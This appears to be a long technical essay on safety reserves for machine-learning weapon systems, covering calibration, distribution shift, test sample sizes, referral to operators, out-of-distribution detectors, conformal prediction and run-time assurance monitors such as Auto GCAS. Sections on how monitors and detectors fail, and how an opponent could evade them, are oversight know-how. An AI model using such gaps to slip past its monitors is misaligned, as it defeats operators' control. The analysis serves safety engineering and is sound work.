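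A model can be accurate and badly calibrated at once. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, examined a neural network that gives the probability that an everyday photograph shows a vehicle instead of an animal. On 10,000 test images its scores were much too close to 0 and 1. They corrected a raw score $x$ with the formula

$$g(x)=\frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma}+(1-x)^{\gamma}},$$

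in which $\delta$ shifts the odds and $\gamma$ stretches or compresses them. With $\delta=\gamma=1$ the score stays as it is. The best fit was $\delta=0.89$ and $\gamma=0.17$, a very strong compression.

By that formula, a raw score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.66. If a weapon with scores like these fired at a raw 0.99, roughly one in three contacts at the threshold would be harmless, instead of one in a hundred. The same distortion makes a low threshold too strict. A raw score of 0.25 corresponds to a probability of about 0.42, so a ship that waited for a raw 0.25 would hold fire against many real missiles. A true probability of 0.99 would require a raw score within about a trillionth of 1. A margin of 0.05 is far too small for errors of this size. The remedy is to recalibrate the scores before setting any threshold, with examples that the developers did not use in training.

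Recalibration assumes that those examples come from the conditions of use. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% when networks trained on photographs had to classify sketches. The paper's method often reduced the error to below 15%, but 15% is still three times the 0.05 margin. Going from photographs to sketches is a bigger change than most sensors will meet, so these errors are probably at the high end of the range.

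Better calibration does not restore accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated detectors for road scenes. In fog, the detectors' scores became more reliable, but they still located objects less well than in clear air. Oksuz and colleagues set a detector's thresholds on familiar data, then tested it on a different set of road images, where its errors were mostly missed objects. Neither method guarantees a particular miss rate once conditions change.

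Even the figure of 0.05 is ambiguous until the developers say what they are averaging over. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which covers detecting people in infrared drone images, shows that the measured calibration error depends on whether it is averaged over images or detections. If one image contains 50 detections and another only one, averaging over images weights them equally, while averaging over detections gives the crowded image 50 times the weight. A detector that is overconfident in crowds could therefore pass when the error is averaged over images but fail when it is averaged over detections.

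Franck and colleagues also designed a chart that signals when a deployed model loses calibration. It needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. A factory that inspects every part can supply those outcomes, but a warship may go months without learning what a distant contact was.

### Recognition in changed conditions

Recent tests indicate roughly how large a safety margin would have to be. Lenhard and colleagues' CST-trained detector missed 53.7% of the drones in test images from its own dataset and 99.9% of those in LRDDv3. The LRDDv3 images are in false colour while the others are grey, which may explain part of the failure, but the viewing angles and scenery also differ.

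A change of camera alone can reduce a network's performance. In the Hamburg2 dataset, two cameras filmed the same flights. A network trained on images from the first camera scored 0.459 on images from the second, against 0.690 for a network trained on the second camera's own images. In the other direction, the scores were nearly equal (0.614 against 0.625). Designers could hardly have predicted this asymmetry from the cameras' specifications, so they would have to measure it for every pair.

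Conditions also vary within a single dataset. The larger network missed 11.9% of drones in scenes over water and 67.8% of those in urban areas. When a drone was about as warm as its background, the miss rate rose from 37.7% to 65.3%. Lenhard and colleagues caution that these effects overlap, because the same image may have a small drone, a cluttered background and low contrast.

Performance drops similarly with other sensors and targets. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), one detector found between 70% and 93% of the targets in three standard datasets but only 30% of the tiny ships in infrared images taken from space. Shaya trained radar classifiers on data collected at certain downward viewing angles and tested them at others. Accuracy was usually above 75% at the training angles, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39%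 at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Most of these tests used civilian vehicles or public research data, and a military system with better sensors may do better. But a margin of a few percentage points could not have covered any of the larger drops.

Choosing a bigger or newer network doesn't reliably help. On CST, the seven networks that Lenhard and colleagues compared scored between 0.648 and 0.759, while a single network scored between 0.131 and 0.747 depending on which datasets it was trained on. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, found that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in new terrain. The ranking of the detectors also changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so the detector that scores best on familiar data may not be the best choice for unfamiliar conditions.

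### Data as a reserve

Training data, which Johnson counts among the safety reserves, can act as one if they cover conditions beyond those the developers expect.

*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reports how much a detector improves when its training data covers the settings where it is used. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images from drones. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 63.3 on new images from its training datasets, 50.8 on a different dataset with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on one filmed from a much lower height. When they added real infrared images from the new settings to the training data, the last two scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. The low-flying dataset required only about 1,000 added images. The detector performed no worse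 in the old settings, so adding this margin, unlike raising a threshold, involved no obvious trade-off.

A force may have no infrared images of a place before it fights there. Ordinary photographs are easier to get, and Eker and colleagues used image generators to turn them into artificial infrared images. The best variants brought the scores to 60.1 and 40.6 with the artificial images alone, and somewhat higher with grey versions of the photographs added. One generator lowered both scores by 4.5 points. It sometimes moved the vehicles within the picture, so the labels copied from the photograph were in the wrong place.

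When the amount of training data is fixed, making it more varied can reduce accuracy. In a test at 45 degrees, Shaya's classifier reached 71.0% accuracy after training only on images taken at 30 degrees. It reached 63.9% when he divided the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees, because fewer of them came from 30 degrees, the angle closer to the test. Developers have to guess the conditions in which the weapon will be used, and the safety margin depends on how accurate that guess is.

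### Testing as a reserve

Engineers can test a beam's strength by loading a sample until it breaks. The equivalent test for a model is a large number of trials, and a model can look much better in a small trial than it is. One example is *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms* (Edwards, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Edwards simulated a drone attack on a ship with a laser weapon and trained several models to predict whether the ship would win. The crew could then choose between "proximity", in which the laser fires at the nearest drone, and "threat", in which it fires only at armed drones. The models did not identify targets, so the results do not measure wrong engagements.

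After training on 273 simulated battles, a classification tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of simple tests) correctly predicted 33 of 34 new outcomes under the threat strategy. That is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 99.9%. In its one error, the tree predicted victory but the ship was lost. The ship had won 89% of the training battles fought with this strategy, so always predicting victory might have been nearly as accurate. Under the proximity strategy, the same tree got 27 of 35 right, or 77%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 90%.

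Edwards then added the new battles to the training data and tested the tree on another random set. Under the threat strategy, it now predicted only 21 of 26 correctly. Chance may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but Edwards found that some of the new swarms lay outside the range of the training data. In one, a large group of fighter drones screened the bombers long enough for them to destroy the ship. The abstract reports a final accuracy of 96%. That figure is based on 420 battles, the same number he used to train the final model, so it seems to measure how well the tree fits its training data.

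Simple arithmetic shows how many trials a strong safety claim would need. Let $q$ be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To support the claim that $q$ is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when $q$ equals 0.001:

$$0.999^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

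About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore needed. One failure raises the number to about 4,700. Even if Edwards's tree had been right all 34 times, the result would have supported only the claim that its failure rate was below about 8%.

A large test set can contain few independent trials. The CST test set contains 70,214 images, but they come from 60 video sequences, and a detector that misses a drone in one frame will often miss it in the next. For a claim about new encounters, the effective number of trials may be much closer to 60. Shaya avoided splitting his radar images randomly between training and testing because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, so the training set would have contained near-copies of the test images.

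The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test, because $q$ depends on $\theta$. Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 trials, and 1% of its real encounters occur in a condition that nobody tested. If it always fails there, its overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 1\approx 0.011,$$

or eleven times the rate that the tests seemed to support. A detector that misses 99.9% of the drones in an unfamiliar dataset comes close to this assumption.

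Testers would have to repeat the 3,000 trials in every condition that needs the same assurance. With four viewing angles and five kinds of terrain, as in ATRNet-STAR, that makes 60,000 trials. Live firings on that scale are not feasible, so most of the trials would have to be simulated. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated radar images do not generalise well to real measurements, because the simulated images do not represent the real ones closely enough. Simulated tests have the same weakness, so 60,000 successes would support a claim only about performance in the simulator until field measurements showed that the simulator matches real conditions.

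## Detecting when the AI's output should not be trusted

No test programme covers every condition a weapon will meet, so its model will sometimes receive inputs for which the tests give no assurance. One protection is a reject option, which lets the model return no label and refer the case elsewhere, usually to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh class this as safe fail, because the model reports that it cannot label a contact reliably and so fails at its task without giving a wrong answer.

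### Referral as a third choice

The engagement threshold assumed that a weapon either fires or holds fire. A reject option adds a third choice. Suppose a wrong engagement costs 20, a missed engagement costs 5, and a referral costs 1, which covers the operator's time and a short delay. If the contact is a threat with probability $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{engage: } 20(1-p),\qquad \text{hold fire: } 5p,\qquad \text{refer: } 1.$$

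Referral has a lower expected loss than holding fire when $p$ is above 0.20, and a lower expected loss than engaging when $p$ is below 0.95. The weapon should therefore refer every contact with $p$ between 0.20 and 0.95 to a person. Without the reject option, it would have a single threshold of 0.80 and would engage a contact at 0.85, with an expected loss of 3 instead of 1 for referral.

For a wrong-engagement cost $W$, a missed-engagement cost $M$ and a referral cost $C$, the referral band is

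$$\frac{C}{M}<p<1-\frac{C}{W}.$$

The band narrows as the loss from referral, $C$, increases. It runs from 0.40 to 0.90 when $C$ is 2 and from 0.60 to 0.85 when $C$ is 3. If delay raises $C$ to 4, both limits equal 0.80 and the band disappears. The reject option then provides no benefit, even though the model is as uncertain as before.

A fixed referral cost is a simplification, because delay does most of its harm when the contact is a threat. Suppose the operator answers too late in 60% of real attacks. A referral then costs $1+0.6\times 5p$, or $1+3p$, and the referral band runs from 0.50 to about 0.83. The weapon would now hold fire on a contact with a 40% chance of being hostile, which it would have referred under the fixed cost. The example also assumes that an operator with enough time decides correctly.

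### Why confidence misleads on unfamiliar inputs

This rule works only if the model's score is close to $p$. A low score for the most likely label usually triggers a referral. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), this technique relies on the assumption that unknown inputs receive low probabilities.

Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why a classifier's confidence may not show whether its output can be trusted. A classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible inputs and is least confident near it. This is reasonable where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs where the classes overlap. But where there are no examples, the boundary reflects only the form of the model, so an input's distance from it means very little.

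A classifier that uses only an aircraft's speed might give odds of $e^{(v-300)/50}$ that a contact is hostile, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. Its score is 0.50 at 300 metres per second and 0.88 at 400. If the fastest contact in the training data flew at 450, the data contain no information about an object falling at 1,500, which might be part of a spent rocket. The formula still gives that object a score within one ten-billionth of 1, so the weapon in the example would engage it without human approval.

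Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, separate two reasons for doubt that a single score combines. They start from the expected loss $T$ of the model's answer and subtract $A$, the loss that would remain if the model had the true probabilities. The difference,

$$E=T-A,$$

is the expected regret, meaning the part of the loss that comes from having too little data. Their proposed predictor declines to answer when $E$ exceeds the cost of rejection.

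Two contacts can both get a score of 0.50 for different reasons. The first resembles thousands of earlier contacts, half of which were hostile. More data would not change its score, so $E$ is zero. The second resembles nothing in the training data, and its true probability of being hostile could equally well be 0 or 1. Holding fire has an expected cost of 2.5 for either contact, but full knowledge would remove all of that cost for the second, so its $E$ is 2.5. With a rejection cost of 1, a rule based on $T$ refers both contacts, while a rule based on $E$ refers only the second.

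For a weapon, the rule based on $T$ seems better. A person may have evidence that the model lacks, such as a reply by radio, and this helps as much with the first contact as with the second. $E$ is more useful to developers, who can use it to decide where to collect more data, but it is hard to calculate. Franc and Paplham illustrate their method with a straight line fitted to ten points, where the possible true relations form a known family, but nobody can list the possibilities for everything a radar might detect.

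### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending any input with a rare combination of features to a person, whatever its score. The system must therefore be able to detect such inputs. The methods below for doing this differ mainly in their assumptions.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model's scores for one input | Accept or refer | Unfamiliar inputs get low scores |
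| Distance detector | The network's internal representation of the input and of known examples | Distance to the nearest known examples | Unfamiliar inputs lie far from familiar ones |
| Operating-domain detector | Position, light, weather and similar readings | Inside or outside the intended conditions | The sensors measure those conditions correctly |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several separately trained networks | An average and a measure of disagreement | The networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs |
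| Conformal prediction | The model's scores and a set of labelled examples kept out of training | A set of possible labels | New cases come from the same conditions as those examples |

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why distance detectors are never perfect. A network learns only the features that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from known ones only in features the network has not learned, the network represents it like a known object and the detector does not flag it. For instance, a network that separates trucks from tanks by outline need not learn markings, so it may represent an ambulance exactly as it does an army truck.

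An operating-domain detector that uses machine learning, for example to recognise fog, will sometimes make mistakes itself. Its developers also need examples of every way the system could leave its intended conditions, and must choose a setting that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms.

*Open Horizons* (2025) shows that a high detection rate can come with many false alarms. The experiment tested four scoring methods with three image networks on general images, not military targets. When the detectors had to reject 95% of the unknown images, the best combination also rejected 37.6% of the known ones. The worst rejected 95.5%, which is no better than random rejection. One distance method had a false-alarm rate of 38.1% with one network and 91.6% with another, so the choice of network mattered more than the formula for measuring distance.

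False alarms at these rates would overwhelm a crew if unfamiliar contacts were rare. If 100 of every 10,000 contacts were unfamiliar, the best combination would flag 95 of them along with about 3,700 familiar ones, so only one alarm in 40 would be for an unfamiliar contact.

These rates are also difficult to measure before a weapon enters service. Once developers have collected examples of a new object, they usually prefer to train the model on them. They can hold some back for testing, but the National Academies point out that the resulting error rate is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

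The assumption is especially weak against a deliberate opponent, who chooses the system's inputs and may make a threat resemble something familiar or cause so many alarms that referral becomes too slow. Detectors built for inputs that are unfamiliar by chance offer little assurance against either tactic. Classifiers also remain vulnerable to manipulated inputs, and the National Academies report that accuracy on one established benchmark of such attacks has not risen much above 70%.

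### A test on radar images

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a distance detector on radar images of ten military vehicles. The team, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks on simulated images and examined four of them in detail. Adding heavy random noise to the training images made the networks much better at classifying real measurements.

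The detector takes the 256 numbers in a network's last hidden layer, scales them to a vector of length 1, and measures the distance to the nearest vector from a reference set of noisy simulated images. The team set the threshold so that about 1% of the reference images would count as unfamiliar. The table gives the range across the four networks, in per cent.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
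|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6 | 93.7–96.1 |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0 | 91.0–99.1 |
| Measured, from similar angles | 15.8–32.1 | 69.0–87.2 |
| Measured, from a steeper angle | 81.6–95.6 | 26.3–80.7 |
| Photographs of household objects | 100 | No correct label |

The detector flagged noise-free simulated images as unfamiliar, but the networks classified nearly all of them correctly. On measured images from similar angles, the detector raised fewer alarms, although the networks made more mistakes. Rainey and colleagues concluded that detecting unfamiliar data is no substitute for measuring accuracy. At the steeper angle, where they had only 114 images of two vehicles, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate.

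On the measured images from similar angles, the four networks made 1,114 errors in total. Based on the team's counts, the detector flagged about 477 of these errors, or 43%, and also flagged 23% of the correctly classified images. The share of errors caught ranged from 23% for one network to 56% for another.

The alarms were somewhat informative, since the AI was wrong on roughly a third of the flagged images, compared with a sixth of the others. Referring the flagged images to a person would reduce errors, but more than half would still get through. The unusual training with heavy noise may have affected these results. The team also tested no unknown vehicles, only household objects and pure noise, which are much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than, say, a foreign truck.

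An unfamiliar object is also not necessarily a threat. *GEPC* (2026) treats radar images of empty sea as familiar and images with ships as unfamiliar, so an alarm means only that something is there. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) aims to identify known drones by their radio signals and put all others in an "unknown" class. An unknown drone might belong to an attacker or to a farmer with a new model, so the "unknown" label is a reason to refer the contact but not evidence of intent.

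### Ensembles

*UA-Net* (2026), a paper on images of nuclear fuel particles, describes an ensemble method in which developers train several copies of the same network separately and use the variance of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Each copy starts from different random settings. The copies should agree where the data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere.

For example, five networks might score a contact at 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.35 and 0.20. A weapon with only the first network would engage. The average is about 0.70, which is in the original referral band, and the wide spread is another reason to ask a person.

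Some evidence from radio signal classification suggests that ensembles are less certain when they are wrong. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) compared an ensemble with a Bayesian neural network, which treats its weights as uncertain and samples from them. The ensemble had wider confidence intervals on its incorrect answers and the highest overall accuracy. The Bayesian network was overconfident, and its uncertainty did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

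An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its networks share. If every training image of a tank shows grass, five networks may all learn to rely on the grass and agree on the wrong label. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, designed an ensemble specifically to reject unknown vehicles. They divided the vehicles in a set of simulated and measured radar images into ten types that the system should recognise, three that it learned to reject, and others that appeared only in the tests. For each amount of measured training data, from none to 250 images, they trained 25 networks. The system rejects a vehicle when

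$$F=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25}\lVert z_k\rVert$$

falls below a threshold, where $\lVert z_k\rVert$ is the length of the vector in the last hidden layer of network $k$. Training pushes this length above 50 for the ten wanted types and towards zero for the three unwanted ones.

The design assumes that a new vehicle will also produce a short vector. This is plausible for a vehicle that shares few features with the wanted types, but less so for one built on the same chassis. Flynn and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of unknown vehicles rejected minus the share of wanted ones rejected, which gives the two error rates equal weight. If the penalty is 20 for accepting an unknown vehicle and 5 for rejecting a wanted one, and there is no referral, that threshold would suit a weapon only if wanted targets were four times as common as unknown vehicles.

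Running several networks also takes more computing than running one. Mohseni and colleagues cite a related method that had to run a steering network 128 times to estimate its uncertainty about one input. If each run took ten milliseconds and the runs were done one after another, the estimate would take almost 1.3 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers nearly 400 metres in that time. Parallel processors can shorten the delay if the weapon has room and power for them.

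### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the right label. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers keep $n$ labelled examples out of training and give each a score $s_i$ for how badly the model's output fits the true label. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for that label. They pick an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the $s_i$ from smallest to largest, and take as the threshold the value at position

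$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

For a new contact, the set contains every label whose misfit is no greater than the threshold.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. Suppose the 95th value is 0.70. The set then includes any label that the model scores at 0.30 or more. A contact with scores of 0.90 for hostile and 0.10 for harmless gets the set {hostile}. One with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, and the weapon can refer it. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the guarantee for distinct scores:

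$$1-\alpha\le P(\text{true label in set})\le 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is between 95% and 96% here. It holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will return both labels very often. A stricter guarantee requires more examples. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, developers need at least 999, because otherwise $k$ is greater than $n$ and the set must always include every label.

The 95% applies to all contacts, but the weapon would act only on those given a single label. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all the errors occur among the single-label sets. If 40% of contacts get both labels, a 5% overall error rate means that 8.3% of the single-label answers are wrong.

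Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, which is called its coverage. The guarantee holds on average across all contacts, so coverage can be lower for some classes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage fell below the promised level when the mix of classes changed. If 98% of the held-out contacts are harmless, and the sets contain the right label for 96% of harmless contacts but only 46% of hostile ones, average coverage is the promised 95%. In an attack where half the contacts are hostile, it would drop to 71%. Developers can set a separate threshold for each class, but they then need enough examples of real attacks to set the one for hostile contacts.

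New conditions also break the guarantee, because it requires the new contact and the held-out examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a correction that gives more weight to examples resembling the new conditions. The weights depend on an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. The correction also requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. If an enemy starts flying attack drones along routes that harmless drones used, that relation has changed, and reweighting old examples will not help.

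Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own guesses as provisional labels, so their method needs no new ones. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, it reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets. When the only labels are hostile and harmless, a larger set contains both, so restoring coverage leads to more referrals.

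### Metacognition

Johnson proposes combining such checks under the name metacognition, a psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking. *Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) distinguishes an object level, which carries out tasks such as perception and planning, from a meta level, which monitors and assesses the object level. In a weapon system, the object level would identify contacts and recommend engagements, and the meta level would estimate whether those outputs should be trusted.

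Johnson lists 14 capabilities for the meta level. Some assess uncertainty in the system's knowledge and outputs, or detect anomalies, unfamiliar situations and situations too complex for the system. Others predict problems such as poor performance, high-risk courses of action, component failures and undesirable emergent behaviour. The meta level would also keep a record of past errors and failures to compare with the present situation. When the meta level finds a likely failure, the system alerts the operator and reverts to manual operation.

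Researchers have demonstrated parts of this list separately. The radar experiments tested ways of recognising unfamiliar images, and Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network to predict the errors of one that steers a car. Predicting emergent behaviour is much further from a working method, because the term covers whatever the designers did not foresee. Johnson's 2022 presentation uses block diagrams to show how the parts would connect, but reports no test of the combination. None of the experiments described here tested a detector with a crew making engagement decisions, so they do not show how many wrong or missed engagements metacognition would prevent.

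Walker, Haase and colleagues (2025) propose a later framework, also theoretical, in *Harnessing Metacognition for Safe and Responsible AI*. They add a "mood" variable that rises after successes and falls after failures. A positive mood makes the system more assertive and a negative one makes it more cautious. They prove that the factor by which mood adjusts decisions always lies between 0 and 1, but this does not make the decisions correct. The idea could be harmful in a weapon, because a ship's software that had correctly dismissed a series of harmless swarms would be at its most confident when the armed one arrived.

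The meta level can also fail, because it uses the same sensors as the classifier and may use the same kinds of learned model. A false alarm wastes time, while a missed one may reassure a crew that should have doubted the recommendation. A monitor with its own sensors would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier, but someone would still have to measure its error rate.

Reverting to manual operation also requires an operator with enough time to take over. This is realistic when planning a strike hours ahead, but in the last seconds of a missile attack, the delay may make referral so harmful that the referral band disappears. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept manual intervention only where there is time for it, and consider only devices like a dead man's switch applicable on a scale of milliseconds. Johnson's diagram of an autonomous system has no human operator, so an alarm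 in such a system has to trigger an automatic response.

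## Bringing the weapon to a safe state after a failure

When an alarm triggers an automatic response, the weapon has to end up in a condition chosen in advance, which engineers call a safe state. DoD defines it as a state whose risk is acceptable for the current mode and environment. The state describes the machine, for instance whether its weapons are armed, and the mode describes what its users are doing with it, such as transporting it or engaging a target. "Weapons armed" is therefore a safe state during an engagement (though, as DoD notes, not for the enemy) but not during transport.

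The guide's glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which the system can harm nobody. No armed weapon meets that definition, so the designers have to use the looser one and decide which risks to which people are acceptable. DoD's example mentions only the risk to the enemy, but a civilian near the target is also in danger, whatever mode the weapon is in.

Safety analysts normally list a system's states and modes, then look for dangerous combinations and transitions. DoD warns that a machine that learns may create new states, and even new modes, that nobody has analysed.

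### Stopping the weapon and confirming that it has stopped

Under DoD's design precept 8, an unmanned system should have an abort function that stops its current activity (such as movement, learning or a firing sequence), puts the system in a safe state and alerts whoever controls it. Under operational precept 10, the abort function should be separate from the AI software so that no AI function can block it. The abort function may also need its own command pathway, because a fault in a shared pathway could disable both normal control and the abort.

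Under design precept 11, if a failure occurs and nobody presses the switch, the system should move by itself to a safe state that its designers or operator configured beforehand. They can easily choose a bad one. In one of DoD's examples, the steering cable of an unmanned boat snapped and the boat went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. That might be harmless on an empty sea but would do harm in a harbour. DoD suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

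In another example, a drone loses contact just after it has armed its weapons and received an order to fire. When contact returns, the target may have moved or the order may no longer stand. DoD wants the drone and its weapons to default to the planned or expected state, and advises designers to consider putting a time limit on the validity of safety-significant commands. Similarly, Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, lecture slides from MIT, advises that any interrupted system should be in a safe state when it resumes, instead of continuing from where it left off.

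People also need to know which state the weapon is in. Under operational precept 2, they should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state, and under precept 3, they should verify its state before starting any task. This matters most when the system has been out of sight or contact, or when a drone lands with a weapon that failed to release. Leveson adds that a missing "armed" signal should not count as evidence that a system is unarmed, since a broken wire would also stop the signal. She also advises against using 0 and 1 to represent safe and armed, because a hardware fault that flips one bit would change one into the other.

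### Run-time assurance

An abort switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Run-time assurance gives that task to a simple, verified program that watches a complex one. DoD cites ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, as an example of the architecture. It works in four steps:

1. The complex function, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A safety monitor works out whether the aircraft would stay within its limits.
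3. If it would, a switch passes the command to the aircraft's controls.
4. If it would not, the switch gives control to a recovery function, whose behaviour engineers have verified.

The safety case depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that verifying these parts does not become harder as the complex function grows, and that engineers need not verify them again when they change that function. They also caution that developers still need some confidence in the complex function.

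The monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at present, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the recovery function can keep the system within its limits from then on. If a vehicle approaches a boundary at speed $v$, can slow down at a rate $a$ and takes a time $\tau$ to react, its distance $d$ from the boundary must satisfy

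$$d\ge v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 50 metres per second needs 275 metres to stop if it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. At twice the speed, it needs 1,050 metres.

Few aircraft have such a convenient formula. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery again and again during the flight. Let $\phi(t;x)$ be the state that the aircraft would reach $t$ seconds after the recovery function took over in state $x$. Let $A$ be the set of permitted states and $B$ a smaller set in which the aircraft can remain indefinitely. State $x$ is safe if

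$$\phi(t;x)\in A\ \text{ for all } 0\le t\le T\quad\text{and}\quad \phi(T;x)\in B.$$

A ground vehicle can meet the second condition by stopping in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so $B$ may be a circle in which it can loiter. The simulation becomes less accurate as $T$ increases. The guarantee fails if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the simulated one, for example because of battle damage.

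Designers must also decide when the complex function regains control. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the system is back in the safe set, while a latched switch waits for a further condition, such as the operator's consent. If a monitor has just blocked a strike on a road, latching seems sensible, because whatever misled the AI may still be there when the next vehicle arrives. But on a ship under missile attack, latching could stop all automatic fire because of one doubtful contact.

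DoD uses the broader term "deterministic checkpoint" for any point where a person or verified software can review what the AI intends to do and intervene. The checkpoint gives the AI a task, compares the resulting plan with the limits, and then either authorises the plan or sends it to the operator with the results. It can also check whether the AI makes decisions at a pace that suits the task, since a plan that stays within every limit is still useless in an engagement if it comes after the missile has arrived.

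### Ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on fighters since 2014, though the system monitors a human pilot instead of a complex function. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The cockpit had already sounded an altitude warning, but the pilot was unconscious, and a safeguard that only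 alerts the operator does not help when the operator cannot respond.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, which may explain the difference. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, but the 98% estimate comes from one of the system's developers. The rescue counts also leave out the times when the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily.

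The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and the Air Force plans to protect more than 3,200 of them with it. Popular Science reported in *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* on the rescue of an F-22, another stealth fighter. The jet was reportedly upside down when the software took over and about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force said in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* that it was still expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16.

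The need to avoid unnecessary interventions limits how cautious such a system can be. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would ruin their attack runs. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance activations as a requirement for run-time assurance. The news site Defence Blog reports that pilots can override Auto GCAS, so pilots annoyed by its interventions could defeat the protection. Leveson notes that people are less likely to bypass a protection system if they can return to normal operation quickly and easily.

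Intervening later causes fewer nuisance activations but leaves less room for error. In the earlier example, a vehicle needed 275 metres to stop. A monitor that acts 400 metres from the boundary can tolerate a position error of 125 metres, but it will also interrupt many drivers who were about to turn. At 280 metres it will interrupt very few, but an error of six metres is enough to put the vehicle over the line.

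In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a newer design that gradually blends the recovery manoeuvre into the pilot's command as the aircraft nears a limit. The blend depends on a number $\lambda$, which rises from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the recovery manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command completely. The team tested the design on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. A pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and area, and the aircraft stayed within them every time.

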